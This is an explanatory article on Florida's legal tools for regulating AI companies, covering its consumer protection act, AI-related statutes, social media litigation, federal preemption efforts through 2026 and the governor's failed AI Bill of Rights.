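# Florida as a State Regulator of Artificial Intelligence

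## Florida's powers over AI companies and how it had used them by late 2025

Florida has no comprehensive law on artificial intelligence (AI) and no agency that licenses or supervises the companies building it. The state regulates those companies through narrow statutes on particular uses of AI, a general consumer protection law from 1973, and its attorney general's lawsuits and investigations. In *Florida Takes Unlikely Lead Role in State Push to Regulate AI* (2026), the trade publication PYMNTS reported on 30 October that Florida was emerging as an aggressive regulator of AI and major technology platforms through litigation, child protection requirements and proposed safeguards. PYMNTS described these measures as a challenge to the federal government's preference for lighter oversight.

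Most of Florida's efforts to regulate AI fall within about a year. In December 2025 Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an "AI Bill of Rights", which the state Senate passed but the House of Representatives declined to take up. Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, then sued the company and asked a court to stop it from developing new models. Before this, Florida had spent four years fighting social media companies in court, and the judges in those cases had already settled some questions about what a state may demand of a technology company.

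### Who can act

The Florida Legislature writes the state's statutes. The Senate and House must both pass the same text before a bill reaches the governor, who can sign or veto it. A governor can also draft a proposal, find a senator to sponsor it and campaign for it around the state, but cannot force a vote in either chamber.

The attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can pursue the same company in both civil and criminal cases. The attorney general heads the Department of Legal Affairs, which brings civil suits for the state, and oversees the Office of Statewide Prosecution, which can bring criminal charges over offenses that span two or more of Florida's judicial circuits. A locally elected state attorney normally prosecutes offenses within a single circuit. Voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, although DeSantis first appointed Uthmeier to the office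 in February 2025 to fill a vacancy.

Florida can regulate AI companies by passing new statutes or enforcing existing ones. A new statute can impose a precise duty on a whole industry in advance, such as getting a parent's consent before opening a child's account. It needs a majority in both chambers, and trade groups can ask a federal judge to block it before the state has applied it to anyone. The attorney general can enforce an existing statute without a vote, but must then persuade a judge that general wording from an earlier decade covers a new product, and a win binds only the company that lost.

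State circuit courts normally hear the attorney general's suits first. A company can try to move a case to federal court (removal), but the federal court will send it back (remand) if it does not belong there. Florida and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, spent well over a year just disputing which court should hear their case.

### Preemption

Federal law limits all of these officials. Preemption is the rule that valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it or enters a field Congress has reserved, and it comes from the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. Lawyers distinguish three kinds:

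- Preemption is *express* when Congress writes into a statute which state laws it displaces. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires parental consent before an online service collects data from children under 13, contains a clause of this sort against inconsistent state rules. So does Section 230, the provision that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others.
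- *Field* preemption needs no such clause. A court infers from the thoroughness of federal regulation, or from the weight of the federal interest, that Congress left the states no room. The safety of nuclear plants is the usual example.
- *Conflict* preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws at once, or when the state law stands in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve.

*Mind the Gap*, a University of Miami Law Review article on the governor's bill, notes that a president's executive order cannot by itself repeal state law, so any preemption of state AI rules has to come from Congress or litigation. That limit shaped the federal efforts against state AI laws in 2025 and 2026.

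In Florida's own cases, the First Amendment, which bars government from abridging the freedom of speech, has mattered more than preemption. Industry groups argued that federal law preempted both of the state's large social media laws, but the appeals courts decided those cases on First Amendment grounds. A state law can violate the First Amendment even if it is compatible with every act of Congress.

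### The consumer protection law

The attorney general acts against AI companies under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA). According to the Florida Bar Journal article *The Unexplored Territory of Unfairness*, the legislature passed the act in 1973 to give consumers stronger protection against commercial wrongdoing and modeled it on the Federal Trade Commission Act. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce the federal act, but FDUTPA also lets private people sue.

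The core prohibition, in the Florida Senate's *Unlawful acts and practices* (2025), covers unfair methods of competition and any act or practice in trade or commerce that is unfair, deceptive or unconscionable. The statute defines none of those adjectives. It instructs judges to give "due consideration and great weight" to how the FTC and the federal courts have read the equivalent federal provision, so the working definitions come from case law:

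- A practice is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances, to that consumer's detriment. An outright false claim qualifies, and so can an implied claim or the omission of something important.
- For *unfair* practices there are two tests in circulation. Florida courts have long used an older federal formula, under which a practice is unfair if it goes against settled public policy and is also immoral, oppressive or seriously harmful to consumers. The FTC's modern test is harder to meet. The injury must be substantial, consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it.
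- *Unconscionable* is a term from contract law. It describes a bargain in which one side had no meaningful choice and the terms grossly favor the other.

The outcome of a case over a product like a chatbot may depend on which unfairness test the judge applies. Under the modern test, a company can answer evidence of harm by pointing to the benefits its other users receive. Under the older one, the state can argue from public policy, and many Florida statutes declare a policy of protecting children. The instruction about federal interpretations also has a fixed date, 1 July 2017, so read literally, it refers judges to guidance that predates today's chatbots.

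Either a local state attorney or the Department of Legal Affairs can enforce the act. The Florida Senate's *Remedies of enforcing authority* (2023) lists three kinds of suit. The state can ask a court to declare that a practice violates the act. It can seek an injunction against anyone who has violated the act, is violating it, "or is otherwise likely to violate" it. It can also recover actual damages on behalf of consumers or government bodies. The injunction is the most far-reaching of these because a judge can issue one before a violation has happened.

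The act also allows fines of up to $10,000 per violation, according to the short guide *Florida Consumer Law* (2010). A single fine of that size would matter little to a large technology company, so the strength of the threat depends on how violations are counted. If a judge treats each affected user as a separate violation, the maximum fine for 10,000 users is $100 million.

Private plaintiffs have fewer remedies. Under the Florida Senate's *Other individual remedies* (2025), anyone aggrieved by a violation may seek a declaration or an injunction, and a person who has suffered a loss may recover actual damages plus attorney's fees and court costs. The act does not cover claims for personal injury or death, so families who blame a chatbot for a death have to rely on other law, such as negligence or product liability, for that part of their claim. The state's civil suit against OpenAI includes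 FDUTPA counts.

### Florida's AI statutes before the governor's bill

By autumn 2025 the legislature had passed several laws that mention AI or plainly cover it. The earliest is part of SB 262, a privacy law that DeSantis signed on 6 June 2023. Greenberg Traurig's *A Detailed Overview of Florida SB 262* divides the law into a "Digital Bill of Rights" for personal data, a part on protecting children online and a ban on government-directed content moderation. The AI provisions are in the first part, which lets consumers opt out of solely automated profiling that feeds into decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as those on loans, housing, insurance, health care or schooling. Companies that do such profiling must also carry out a data protection assessment. Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* gives the effective date as 1 July 2024 and the maximum penalty as $50,000 per violation.

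DeSantis signed HB 919, a law on political advertising, on 26 April 2024. According to Chambers' *Florida and the Future of AI* (2026), a guide by lawyers at the firm Sidley Austin, the law requires a set disclaimer on certain political ads made wholly or partly with generative AI if their purpose is to injure a candidate or to deceive voters about a ballot issue. Omitting the disclaimer is a first-degree misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $1,000, and the Florida Elections Commission can also impose civil penalties. The statute does not stop a campaign from running a fabricated video of an opponent if the video carries the disclaimer.

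Three further laws concern sexual images. SB 1680 extended the child pornography statutes to computer-generated images of a fictitious person whom a reasonable viewer would take for a real minor engaged in sexual conduct. The existing criminal penalties apply, and Orrick dates the change to 1 January 2025. Prosecutors no longer have to show that the image depicts a real child. The law is most open to challenge on this point, because the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on similar computer-made images in 2002.

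The other two protect identifiable people of any age. Brooke's Law, which DeSantis signed on 10 June 2025, requires websites, online services and apps to run a clearly described process through which a person can demand the removal of an altered sexual depiction shared without consent. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. Chambers notes that a platform complying in good faith gets immunity, while one that fails to comply reasonably may violate FDUTPA. HB 757, in force since 1 October 2025, is aimed at individuals. It makes producing, soliciting or possessing AI-generated sexual depictions of people without their consent a third-degree felony, punishable by up to five years in prison.

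These statutes regulate campaigns, people who make or keep certain images, sites that host them, and businesses that profile their customers. None of them sets rules for how developers train or test models, or for how a chatbot should behave with a 13-year-old user. Florida State University College of Law's *Florida's Regulatory Posture in a National AI Patchwork* called the state's strategy "measured" and contrasted it with the broader regimes of California and Colorado. A companion piece, *Looking Ahead*, judged that Florida was neither an outlier nor "an aggressive first mover". That seems right as an account of Florida's statutes on AI in 2025, though the state had been more aggressive in regulating social media.

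### SB 7072 and control over what platforms publish

The first of the social media laws, SB 7072 of 2021, arose from Florida Republicans' belief that the large platforms were suppressing conservatives. It barred platforms from suspending political candidates' accounts, with penalties of up to $250,000 a day, and exempted companies that owned a theme park, according to ITPro's *Judge blocks Florida's social media law*. It also required platforms to publish their moderation standards and apply them consistently, change their rules no more than once every 30 days, explain individual moderation decisions, and give special treatment to posts by journalistic enterprises and posts by or about candidates.

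Two trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), sued on 27 May 2021. Their members include Meta, TikTok and Snap. Judge Robert Hinkle blocked the main provisions the day before the law was due to take effect, by means of a preliminary injunction, a court order that restrains a party while a lawsuit is pending. (Florida's own courts call the same thing a temporary injunction.)

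In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, upheld most of that order. Florida had argued that platforms were common carriers, like telephone companies, which must serve everyone. EFF (2022), the digital rights group whose brief the court drew on, reported the court's answer that a state cannot take away a company's First Amendment rights merely by calling it a common carrier. On this view, moderation is editorial judgment, so a state cannot order a platform to carry a candidate's posts, just as it cannot order a newspaper to print the candidate's columns.

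The court found nine provisions likely unconstitutional and three likely valid, as listed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026). The three likely valid provisions require companies to publish their standards, give notice of rule changes and disclose view counts. All three require a company to state facts about its own service. The duty to explain each moderation decision resembles these disclosure rules, but the court found it likely unconstitutional because of the burden it would place on companies that remove millions of posts.

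On 1 July 2024 the US Supreme Court set aside the Eleventh Circuit's decision because the lower courts had not weighed the law's unconstitutional applications against its legitimate ones. They needed to do so because the trade associations had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law in all its applications at once and succeeds only if the unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with the legitimate ones. But a majority wrote that a platform makes expressive choices protected by the First Amendment when it uses its own standards to compile other people's posts into a feed.

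Back in Tallahassee, Hinkle refused on 18 June 2026 to decide the case without a trial, holding that the facts about how widely the law reaches were still in dispute, including its reach beyond what most people would call social media. He found that the governor's signing statement and legislators' remarks showed "rather clearly" that the law was viewpoint-based. He also found one provision impossible to obey as written, because it forbade platforms to place posts by or about candidates either above or below other posts. *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the dispute would go to trial before the judge alone in September 2026. As of the June order, both sides were still complying with the injunction as narrowed in 2022, so most of the contested law had never operated in the five years since it passed.

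Hinkle's order also has some bearing on AI. Florida argued that algorithms now choose what users see, so no human expression is left to protect. Hinkle disagreed because people write the standards and build them into the algorithms, and he held that the First Amendment applies to "mixed curation" by humans and machines. But he added that a platform might have to accept regulation that would be unconstitutional elsewhere if its main activity is showing people whatever will keep them engaged, which is the activity Florida's next law targeted.

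### HB 3 and limits on design

HB 3, which DeSantis signed in March 2024, bars children under 14 from holding accounts on certain social media platforms and requires a parent's consent at 14 or 15. Its definition of a platform has four parts, and a service must meet all of them:

1. It lets users upload content or view the content or activity of other users.
2. At least 10 percent of its daily users under 16 spend two hours a day or more on it, on average.
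3. It uses algorithms that analyze user data to select content.
4. It has at least one "addictive feature" from a list that includes infinite scrolling, auto-play video, push notifications, live-streaming and displays of likes or shares.

The definition does not mention the content of posts. A platform that knowingly or recklessly violates the law faces civil penalties from the state and lawsuits from the minors who held the accounts, as the law firm Losey explains.

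NetChoice and CCIA sued again on 28 October 2024. Judge Mark Walker dismissed the case in March 2025 because the associations had not shown standing, meaning a sufficient stake to sue. They filed an amended complaint two weeks later, and on 3 June 2025 he granted them a preliminary injunction. Uthmeier's press secretary told Fortune (2025) that the platforms had no "constitutional right to addict kids to their products" and promised an immediate appeal.

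The state won two rulings in that appeal. On 25 November 2025, a divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit suspended the injunction, which made HB 3 enforceable during the appeal. Judge Branch wrote the opinion in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier* (2025).

The first question was whether the First Amendment applied at all. Florida argued that HB 3 only regulates contracts between platforms and children. Branch rejected that argument because the law restricts who may speak and listen in places where much public conversation happens, and because it burdens adults as well as minors.

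Branch next considered whether HB 3 regulates speech based on its content. A law that does so must survive strict scrutiny, which few laws do, while a content-neutral law is subject to the less demanding intermediate scrutiny. The associations argued that HB 3 singles out "social" speech and does not cover services such as Disney+ and Hulu, which use some of the same features. Branch concluded that the law was likely content-neutral, because social speech can be about anything and a legislature may address part of a problem without addressing all of it.

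Under the intermediate test, the state must have a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Walker had agreed with the state that the law was content-neutral and that protecting young users was important. He and the appeals judges disagreed only on whether the law burdened too much speech, and Branch held that its restrictions were limited enough.

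In a dissent quoted by the Tampa public radio station WUSF (2025), Judge Robin Rosenbaum wrote that for minors the law is "a categorical ban on speech" on the platforms it covers. She also objected that it forces platforms to demand identifying information from every user, including adults, which would discourage people from speaking about politics, religion or family. The objection about adults is probably harder to answer, since a site cannot tell who is under 14 without also checking people who are 14 or older.

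On 14 October 2026 a three-judge panel of the same court went further and threw out Walker's injunction, this time unanimously. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected by HB3" (The Straits Times, *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media*, 2026). The judges accepted that HB 3 implicates free speech but found that it would likely survive a full challenge, Ed White of the Associated Press reported in *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026). That finding was preliminary, and the case returned to Walker's court in Tallahassee. The associations had also claimed that the law is too vague and that federal law preempts it, but they had not relied on either claim in asking for the injunction. As of mid-October 2026 NetChoice said it was evaluating its options.

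SB 7072 and HB 3 fared differently in court mainly because of what the state was trying to control. In 2021 Florida tried to change which posts people would see, and its leaders announced a political reason for doing so. In 2024 it regulated the age of account holders and how the product worked, and the associations could point to no evidence that legislators disliked any message. If the same distinction applied to AI, rules on a chatbot's design, on parental consent or on telling users that they are talking to a machine would be much safer from challenge than rules about which opinions a chatbot may express. This is only an analogy, because both cases concern companies that arrange what other people have written, while a chatbot composes its own replies.

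### Suits and subpoenas against platforms

On 21 April 2025, while the challenge to HB 3 was still pending, Uthmeier sued Snap in a state court in Santa Rosa County, alleging that Snapchat used addictive features unlawfully and opened accounts for children too young to have them. Snap replied that the law and the suit both unconstitutionally restricted teenagers' speech. On 21 May it removed the case to federal court, where it, too, came before Walker.

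In August 2025, Walker refused to return the case to state court. He also refused to order Snap to comply with HB 3 during the suit because he thought the law likely unconstitutional, as Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025) reported. The Eleventh Circuit vacated Walker's decision on 14 October 2026 and held that the suit belongs in state court, in a separate ruling issued alongside the one on HB 3, according to The Straits Times. Eighteen months after filing, Florida had won its bid to have the case heard in state court, and an appeals court had found HB 3 probably valid, but the state had not yet won anything from Snap.

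Uthmeier also used the state's enforcement suit to argue that federal judges should abstain from the associations' challenge to HB 3. Walker and the Eleventh Circuit both refused because the federal case had already gone through filings, hearings and discovery before the state sued anyone.

Other platforms received subpoenas, which are orders to produce documents or testimony. In October 2025 Uthmeier announced criminal subpoenas to Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, as part of an inquiry into adults who use it to prey on minors. A subpoena shows only that an investigation exists. Using criminal process against a technology company over harm to its young users was unusual, and Uthmeier did so again with OpenAI in 2026.

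He also sued pornography companies for failing to follow the state's age verification rules, Biometric Update noted. Axios' *Inside Florida's push to regulate AI* (2026) reported that lawmakers' efforts against social media and pornography sites had led to litigation and, in some cases, to companies blocking access across the entire state. In work concerning China, a unit in the attorney general's office subpoenaed medical device makers, demanding audits to establish whether patient or biometric data was going to foreign servers, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026).

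None of these actions depended on a statute about AI, and HB 3 is a poor fit for chatbots. Its definition covers services that select content for users by algorithm and hold their attention with listed features such as infinite scrolling. A chatbot may have none of those features except push notifications, and it is doubtful that generating a reply counts as selecting content. At the end of 2025, an attorney general acting against a chatbot company over harm to a child therefore had to rely on FDUTPA, ordinary criminal law and common-law claims. The legislature would have to write any duty specific to chatbots.

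## Federal efforts to limit state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

PYMNTS contrasted Florida's approach with the federal preference for lighter oversight. President Donald Trump's administration has asked for few new rules on AI companies and has tried to stop states from writing their own. The effort to block state laws began in Congress in the spring of 2025, several months before DeSantis proposed his AI Bill of Rights.

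### The moratorium votes of 2025

On 22 May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties and laws that treat AI the same way as other technology. It would not have created federal rules to replace the state laws it suspended. The vote is a poor measure of support for the moratorium on state AI laws, because members were voting on a large budget bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said afterward that she had not known it was in the bill.

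In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the provision so that states would have to pause their AI laws to get a share of new broadband money. He then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal and moved to delete the provision, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted for deletion once the deal collapsed.

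Quinlan (2025) reported on 19 November, in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, that Republicans were circulating new preemption language. House leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill but left it out in December, so neither chamber voted on it.

### The December 2025 executive order

On 11 December 2025 Trump issued Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It declares a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework, and it gives federal officials a series of instructions:

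1. The US Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with this policy. The order suggests three grounds: that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment.
2. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and to pick out those the task force should challenge. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require AI models to alter their truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
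3. The Commerce Department also had 90 days to set conditions on money left in the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which pays for internet connections in places without good service. States with laws on the list would lose their "non-deployment" funds, the part not spent on building networks, as far as federal law allows.
4. Every federal agency had to review its discretionary grants and decide whether to attach a similar condition. A state that already had an offending law could qualify by agreeing not to enforce it while receiving the money.
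5. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Its 90 days would run only from the publication of the Commerce Department's list.
6. The FTC had 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts a state law that requires changes to a model's truthful outputs.
7. Two White House advisers had to draft a recommendation to Congress for a preemption law. The draft could not propose to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The order left room for further exceptions.

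The child safety exception matters most to Florida, but it limits only what the advisers could recommend to Congress. The order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges, and the order's suggested grounds are uncertain. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the commerce argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. This doctrine bars states from discriminating against or unduly burdening interstate trade, even where Congress has passed no law. The Supreme Court made such claims harder in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pork affected. The second ground requires a federal regulation that conflicts with the state law,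 and few federal regulations cover AI. Trump had revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI in January 2025.

The funding conditions have a similar weakness. Congress sets the purpose of federal grants, and an agency can add only conditions the statute permits. A state that lost broadband money over a chatbot law could sue, arguing that Congress never made the money depend on AI policy.

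### How agencies carried out the order

The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, on schedule. The Commerce Department's list was supposed to come next because, according to the law firm Baker Botts, under the order the department would first identify laws and then refer them to the task force.

The list, the broadband conditions and the FTC's statement were all due on 11 March. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the agencies had not completed or publicly announced any of them. Axios also found that White House officials were meanwhile calling legislators in Republican states to get particular AI bills changed. Such calls need no statute or court ruling, and they may have influenced Republican legislatures more than the formal steps did. The leaders of the Florida House also said that AI was a matter for the federal government.

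The broadband money remained in doubt through the summer. Arielle Roth, the official in charge, told a House subcommittee on 30 June that guidance on about $20 billion would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). On 3 September her agency announced that some of the remaining $21 billion would go to homes and businesses that still lacked service. The next day it said that more guidance on non-deployment funds was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*).

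The FTC published a proposed statement in July 2026, almost four months late. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the statement would treat an AI company as deceptive if the company distorted its system's outputs toward undisclosed aims, such as an ideological agenda, instead of what users ask for or reasonably expect. The FTC (2026) also argued that a state law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

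The digital rights group EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced, and that the agency would itself violate the First Amendment by judging which AI outputs are accurate enough. The preemption objection seems strong, because a policy statement explains how an agency reads the law and lacks the force of a regulation. The statement would probably also have little effect on how Florida courts define deception, because FDUTPA has a 2017 cutoff for federal interpretations.

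### Lawsuits against state laws

In April 2026, the Justice Department moved to join Elon Musk's AI company xAI in its lawsuit against Colorado's AI act, without waiting for the Commerce Department's list. xAI had sued on 9 April to block the act, which prohibited "algorithmic discrimination" in consequential decisions and was due to take effect on 30 June. The law firm Proskauer (2026) described the department's move as apparently the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December order.

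The Justice Department based its case on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, not on preemption or interstate commerce. It alleged that Colorado required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcome by race or sex but exempted discrimination meant to advance diversity. That argument would be of little use against a Florida law on parental consent or chatbot disclosures.

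Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. By July the state had abandoned the contested rules. Arnold & Porter call the act "since-revised", and *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes the regulations as already repealed. The federal government's influence on that result is hard to measure because Colorado lawmakers were trying to amend the act before the Justice Department intervened.

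In August the department also supported xAI in a suit against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives the government's view of a case it has not joined. Florida's laws on such images are less exposed to this kind of challenge because they do not ban the technology.

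xAI started both of these cases. As of early December 2026 the Justice Department does not appear to have sued Florida or singled out any of its AI laws, and Colorado is the only state that the December order names. There was little for it to attack in Florida, where no enacted statute dictates what a model may say. A rule that chatbots must tell users they are machines could be more vulnerable. The order tells officials to look for unconstitutional disclosure requirements, and *Mind the Gap* identifies this as a possible source of conflict with the governor's bill.

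### The preemption bills of 2026

The White House sent Congress its recommendation, a four-page list of priorities, in March 2026. The White House asked for a national AI standard that would preempt some state laws but preserve state powers over child protection, zoning, procurement and public services, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The order had required the child safety exception.

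On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025, which covered AI in general and did not give the largest developers new federal obligations.

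Labor unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release. An AI safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Senate negotiators were discussing a stronger version by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a Reuters report, said the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, legally requiring them to take reasonable precautions against harm. It would also let the federal government block the release of unsafe models and override state AI laws. The day after Stan's article, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was still no consensus and that Trump remained opposed to regulation.

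Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress after winning them in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects this change to leave the differing state laws in place for now but sees a chance of a federal standard. Since Democrats objected to the June draft, a new bill would probably need stronger federal duties or weaker preemption to win their support, and Trump could veto it.

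### Early access to models and the export control on Anthropic

While trying to limit state AI laws, the administration became more involved with AI companies. In June 2026 Trump issued an order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argued that the government had nevertheless created a licensing system in practice.

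Much of Lawfare's argument is based on what happened to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, after Anthropic's partners had pointed out ways to get around the models' safeguards. The models returned on 1 July. Export controls can apply to people as well as goods, because giving a foreigner access to a controlled technology may count as exporting it. The Wilson Center describes this control as a temporary limit on access by people who were not "US persons". Lawfare also reported that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

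A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products for more than two weeks has a strong reason to join a voluntary program. Outsiders cannot easily judge how voluntary the program is because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

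In November the Justice Department created a second task force, separate from the one that challenges state laws, to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement against the misuse of AI. Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the new task force will be the department's main link to a White House body called the Super Intelligence Force.

PYMNTS's description of a light federal approach is therefore only partly accurate. It fits ordinary consumer products, because Congress has passed no general AI statute and the administration has opposed state rules on discrimination and tried to limit disclosure requirements. But federal officials have intervened in the release of the most capable models, taking a leading company's products off the market and asking another to restrict a launch. Florida had taken neither step. Its efforts to protect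 children from chatbots mostly concern matters on which the federal government has set few rules, while its request that a court halt OpenAI's development of new models concerns an area where the federal government is already active.

### The arguments over a single national rule

The administration's main argument is that AI companies sell to one national market. According to the December order, state-by-state regulation creates "50 different regulatory regimes", and compliance is hardest for start-ups. In the order, the administration also objects that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders and that others force companies to build ideological bias into their models. All of these complaints rest on the claim that the United States is in a race with its adversaries, which American companies will win only if they are free of cumbersome regulation.

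Republican Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy told the Commerce Secretary in a letter that states had enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, almost 50 percent more than in the previous year, according to an announcement from Evans's office. Langworthy added that the country could not let China set the global rules.

The figure shows that legislatures are active, but a count of laws is a poor measure of what they cost developers. Florida's own AI laws, for instance, do not require developers to change how they train or test models. The argument for one national rule is much stronger when states regulate training or testing, because a company normally trains one model for the whole country and the strictest state could set the standard for everyone. The argument is weaker for age checks and notices to users, which a company can switch on in one state and leave off in another, although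 even these cost a small firm money.

DeSantis, a Republican like Trump, opposed preemption before Trump signed the order. Announcing his AI proposals on 4 December 2025, he criticized people who wanted to "give Big Tech whatever they want", according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida’s DeSantis Proposes New AI Safeguards on Privacy, Minors* (2025). The state Senate's version of his plan was filed 11 days after the signing.

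He returned to the subject on 11 June 2026, after reports that the White House and its allies in Congress were looking for ways to revive preemption. He said that blocking state laws without a broader federal framework would be an "amnesty for Big Tech" (Washington Examiner, *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*, 2026). The term fits a law that suspends duties imposed by states without replacing them, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. It fits the 2026 bills less well, because they would have subjected the largest developers to audits or a duty of care.

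The stated positions of the administration and DeSantis are closer than this exchange suggests. The administration's recommendation would leave child protection to the states, and DeSantis objected to preemption without a federal framework. They still disagree about how much federal regulation would justify displacing state law and who should enforce the federal rules. COPPA is one model for a compromise because it has a preemption clause but also lets state attorneys general enforce the federal rules in federal court.

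### Which of Florida's tools a preemption law would reach

A chatbot statute would be the most exposed to federal preemption because it would regulate AI by name. Whether it survived would depend on the wording of the federal law. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the House draft covered state laws "related to AI development". A requirement to get a parent's consent before opening a child's account would have a good chance of surviving because it concerns a finished product. A duty to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm would be less certain to survive, since a company might have to retrain the model to comply and could then argue that the duty regulates development. A federal exception for child safety would preserve both rules for minors but might not preserve the same protections for adults.

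The attorney general's consumer protection suits would be safer from federal limits because FDUTPA applies to every business, and even supporters of a national standard accept a role for such laws. Evans and Langworthy recognized in their letter, released by Evans's office, that "existing laws of general applicability" already protect consumers from many AI risks.

Such a suit could still be at risk if Congress barred states from imposing any different "requirement", as some preemption clauses do. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court read that word to include duties that arise from ordinary injury claims, so similar language might also preempt claims under a general law like FDUTPA. The remedy could also put the suit at risk. An injunction against developing new models would look very much like state regulation of AI development, while an order to pay damages for past deception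 would leave a company free to design its models as it likes. A company could raise preemption as a defense in a Florida court, but to move the case to federal court on that ground, it would have to meet the much stricter test of complete preemption. A federal judge has ruled on that test in Florida's suit against OpenAI.

Criminal prosecutions would probably be the safest of the three. States have always written and enforced most criminal law, and the 2025 House moratorium expressly exempted provisions with criminal penalties. A prosecutor who charges a company under a general homicide or fraud statute is not relying on an AI law. Congress could still pass a clause protecting developers from criminal liability for what their models produce, but the clause would have to be clear, because courts hesitate to infer that Congress meant to displace state criminal law.

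The timing of a federal law would also affect pending cases. Courts generally presume that a new statute does not cancel liability for past conduct unless Congress says so, which would help Florida keep its claims for damages and penalties. When deciding whether to grant an injunction, however, they usually apply the law in force on the day they rule. A preemption act could therefore end Florida's attempt to restrict OpenAI's future models while allowing the rest of the lawsuit to continue.

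## The governor's AI Bill of Rights and its failure in the 2026 legislature

On 4 December 2025, a week before Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws, DeSantis announced a plan for consumer protections, which he called an AI Bill of Rights, and for limits on the large data centers that run AI systems. The Senate passed the AI Bill of Rights twice in 2026, by 35 votes to 2 and then by 37 to 1, but the House never voted on it. A weaker version of the data center limits became law in May.

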